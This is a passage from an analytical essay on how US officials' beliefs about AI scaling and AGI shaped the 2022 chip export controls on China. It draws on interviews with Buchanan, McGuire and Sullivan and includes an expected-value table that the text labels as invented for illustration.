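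Speaking only for himself, Buchanan said he had believed since before he joined the government that AI mattered for national security and that computing power mattered for AI. When he and his colleagues made their case to other officials, he recalled, the facts about China's military use of American chips were indisputable, "and that's kind of all you need". Allen suggested that the policy would have been easier to explain to allies if the government had set out its view of computing power and AI at the time. Buchanan replied that Sullivan had tried to do this in his speech, but conceded that the explanation was "not in the filing" from BIS.

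He was more forthcoming a year later, when he told ChinaTalk that the scaling laws and GPT-3 had been enough to convince him and others joining the administration, although he couldn't prove in 2021 that he was right. But he said the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". When he and his colleagues justified the controls, they talked about nuclear weapons, "cryptologic modeling" and other uses of the chips before they considered very powerful AI.

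The reference to cryptology supports the New York Times's 2022 report that officials were worried about Chinese codebreaking, which BIS did not mention in the preamble. It also suggests that officials made a broader case to one another than they published, though that case still concerned uses that required no great advance in AI.

Buchanan has reasons to favour this account. He is proud that the administration acted "before the whole world woke up", so it suits him to stress how early he understood AI. It also suits him to say that the controls don't depend on AGI, because this defends them against objections from anyone who thinks AGI is far away. The 2020 article supports the claim that he understood AI early. The argument that the controls don't depend on AGI can be judged on its merits, whatever his motives, but it doesn't show how much AGI mattered to him personally.

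McGuire goes further than Buchanan in describing what the group expected. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast with the writer Sebastian Mallaby, he says that in 2021 and 2022 "we had a theory" that the scaling laws would hold, so AI would improve exponentially and computing power would become much more important. He and his colleagues expected AI to make logistical decisions in war, make better battlefield decisions than commanders, pilot autonomous systems and give the side with the better AI an advantage in cyberattack and defence. The preamble covers decision making, logistics and autonomous systems in much more modest terms, and it doesn't list cyberattacks.

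According to McGuire, some colleagues were completely sure that the scaling laws would hold. He thinks he was among those who considered it "a strong possibility, but not at all a guarantee". Admitting this uncertainty makes his account more believable, because someone who only wanted credit for foresight would have claimed to be certain. Still, he was speaking more than three years after ChatGPT's release, and unlike Buchanan, he has no well-known article from before 2021 to check his memory against.

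### Sullivan and the Situation Room exercise

Sullivan's beliefs matter more than his staff's because he had the authority to take the proposal to the President. They are also harder to determine. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded in the summer of 2025, he calls the arrival of powerful AI within a couple of years "a distinct possibility" that policymakers have to plan for. He doesn't think it is inevitable by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very capable people disagree about the timing. He says he took the possibility very seriously as national security adviser, but doesn't say when in his four years in the job he began to.

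He recalls that demonstrations of language models "early in my time" in office made an impression on him. That probably means 2021 or 2022, and if so, he had seen the technology at work before he approved the controls. But he describes himself as a linear, concrete thinker who has trouble with ideas such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He therefore seems unlikely to have based a major trade restriction mainly on a forecast of AGI.

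On the same podcast he describes the "original impetus" for the controls as a refusal to give a serious competitor something it could use to gain a national security advantage. He had just been talking about the benefits of leading at the frontier of AI, so he may have meant that AI leadership was also an aim in 2022. But he adds that generative AI and large language models later "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard". If language models changed the policy's scope after it began, they can't have been the whole reason for it.

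He gave AI a larger role in his later descriptions of the controls. In October 2022, when he called them "carefully tailored", he cited weapons and surveillance. In January 2026 he told The Verge that the administration had restricted sales of advanced chips to China "for use for training of frontier AI models", and in March 2026 he told The Wire China about a conviction in 2022 that AI would transform nearly everything. The interviewers asked different questions, which may explain some of the difference. He may also be describing the original decision in today's terms, since training frontier models has become the best-known use of these chips.

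The same interview, The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, contains the strongest suggestion that senior officials discussed AGI in 2022. Tina Nguyen writes that Sullivan organized an exercise in the White House Situation Room that year, in which several agencies considered how a US-China AI arms race might develop, including trade wars, real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI". The details and results are classified.

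Both the year and the mention of AGI come from Nguyen's introduction. Sullivan repeats neither in the published answers, and the article gives no month. He does say that officials hadn't considered "rolling back our export controls" and that their scenarios assumed the policy would continue. This suggests that the exercise took place after the October rule, or that the participants took a planned rule for granted. If it took place after the rule, the exercise can't have been a reason for issuing it. If it took place before, officials were studying what might follow from a policy they had already chosen. Governments also rehearse events they consider unlikely, so an exercise that included AGI would show only that officials thought AGI worth preparing for.

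### From a few staff members to several departments

Five people with strong views about computing power can't issue a regulation, and Buchanan describes the process of working with other departments as "a slog". In one meeting, he recalls, somebody told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory but that the people in the room were dealing with practice. He thinks some of this resistance was fair, because the government was about to cut the world's most populous country off from the products of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. (China was still the most populous country in 2022.)

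The group probably had the most influence at the start. BIS received information from the National Security Council before it began developing the rule. This fits Buchanan's account of a White House group that arrived with the idea in 2021 and spent the next two years getting it adopted. At CSIS, he gave Sullivan and Biden great credit for listening to "a bunch of tech folks" and studying the details when few people in Washington cared about AI.

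Officials who heard the argument about scaling laws may not have been persuaded by it. According to Buchanan, he and his colleagues based their case to other officials on what China's military was already doing. A Defense Department official could have approved the rule because of hypersonic missiles, and an Energy Department official because of nuclear simulation, without either having an opinion about scaling laws. The designers' expectations of future AI help explain who proposed the policy and why they were so persistent, but do much less to explain why other officials agreed to it.

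### When a forecast changes the decision

According to McGuire, colleagues with different expectations could support the same rule because they all thought the return on the policy was "very positive, no matter what". If they expected a net benefit whether or not scaling continued, they could prefer the policy to doing nothing without agreeing on how likely scaling was to continue.

McGuire explains at length the value of the controls if AI keeps improving, but says little about their value if it doesn't. Buchanan's list of military uses provides part of that second case, since a weapons laboratory can benefit from fast chips even if language models stop improving. But lost American sales and a stronger Chinese chip industry count against the policy in either case, and could outweigh its benefits if AI stops improving.

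The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. The last three columns give the expected benefit for three values of *p*.

| Policy | *H* | *N* | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new controls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controls on military buyers and supercomputers only | 3 | 2 | 2.05 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Country-wide controls, low cost | 18 | 1 | 1.85 | 2.7 | 9.5 |
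| Country-wide controls, high cost | 13 | −4 | −3.15 | −2.3 | 4.5 |

If the costs are low, the country-wide controls are better than doing nothing whatever the value of *p*, as McGuire says, but better than the narrow controls only if *p* is above about 6 percent. If the costs are high, they are better than doing nothing only if *p* is above about 24 percent, and better than the narrow controls only if it is above about 38 percent.

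McGuire's argument therefore supports having controls over having none, if their costs are low. It doesn't show that the government should have chosen a country-wide rule over a narrower one, and a forecast about AI can change that decision. But if narrow controls hardly work because military buyers get their chips through civilian companies, a low-cost country-wide rule is the better choice even without a forecast.

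The disagreement about scaling probably made no difference to the basic choice for the people in McGuire's group, since somebody who was certain and somebody who saw a strong possibility would both be well above the thresholds in this example. Their confidence mattered more for how far and how fast to go. Buchanan, who calls his own view "maximalist", says he would have liked "to do even more, even faster", with earlier limits on high-bandwidth memory and perhaps a near-total ban on chipmaking equipment from any country. Sullivan had to weigh such proposals against other concerns.

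The forecast also affects whether officials could safely delay the controls. They might have let chip sales continue and stopped them only if AI became alarmingly powerful, an option that Khan and Flynn's earlier plan would have left open. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that such a cutoff would take a few years to have an effect. Chips already in China would keep working, and Chinese companies could keep training models on them. Waiting for better evidence is sensible if AI improves slowly enough to make that delay tolerable, but if AI improves quickly, the cutoff could take effect too late to matter.

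The size of *H* is also open to dispute. Mallaby argued that a lead of three to six months in the best models may matter less than how quickly each country puts them to use. McGuire partly agreed, but said that faster adoption could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. He expected the controls to have more effect over time, because each new generation of models would need more chips. Buchanan made a point similar to Mallaby's, using the example of the tank, which Britain and France developed in the First World War and Germany used more effectively at the start of the Second. He said that a lead in computing "buys us time", but is worth nothing if the United States doesn't use it.

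The controls could also do more harm if AI becomes very powerful. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, compared them to the American oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor, since a country that thinks it is losing access to a decisive resource may decide to fight while it still can. Sullivan answered that he had seen no sign that China took that view, and that a restriction on the best chips is much narrower than an oil embargo. He added that people who make this argument often say the controls don't work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they could drive China to war. His reply is persuasive about China's behaviour so far, but the comparison would fit better if chips came to matter as much as oil did in 1941.

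Scaling could also continue without leading to AGI. McGuire says he and his colleagues thought a model that could think as well as people "even at niche tasks, let alone at every task" would be extraordinarily valuable. They thought a model that outperformed human experts only at finding software weaknesses could have justified the controls.
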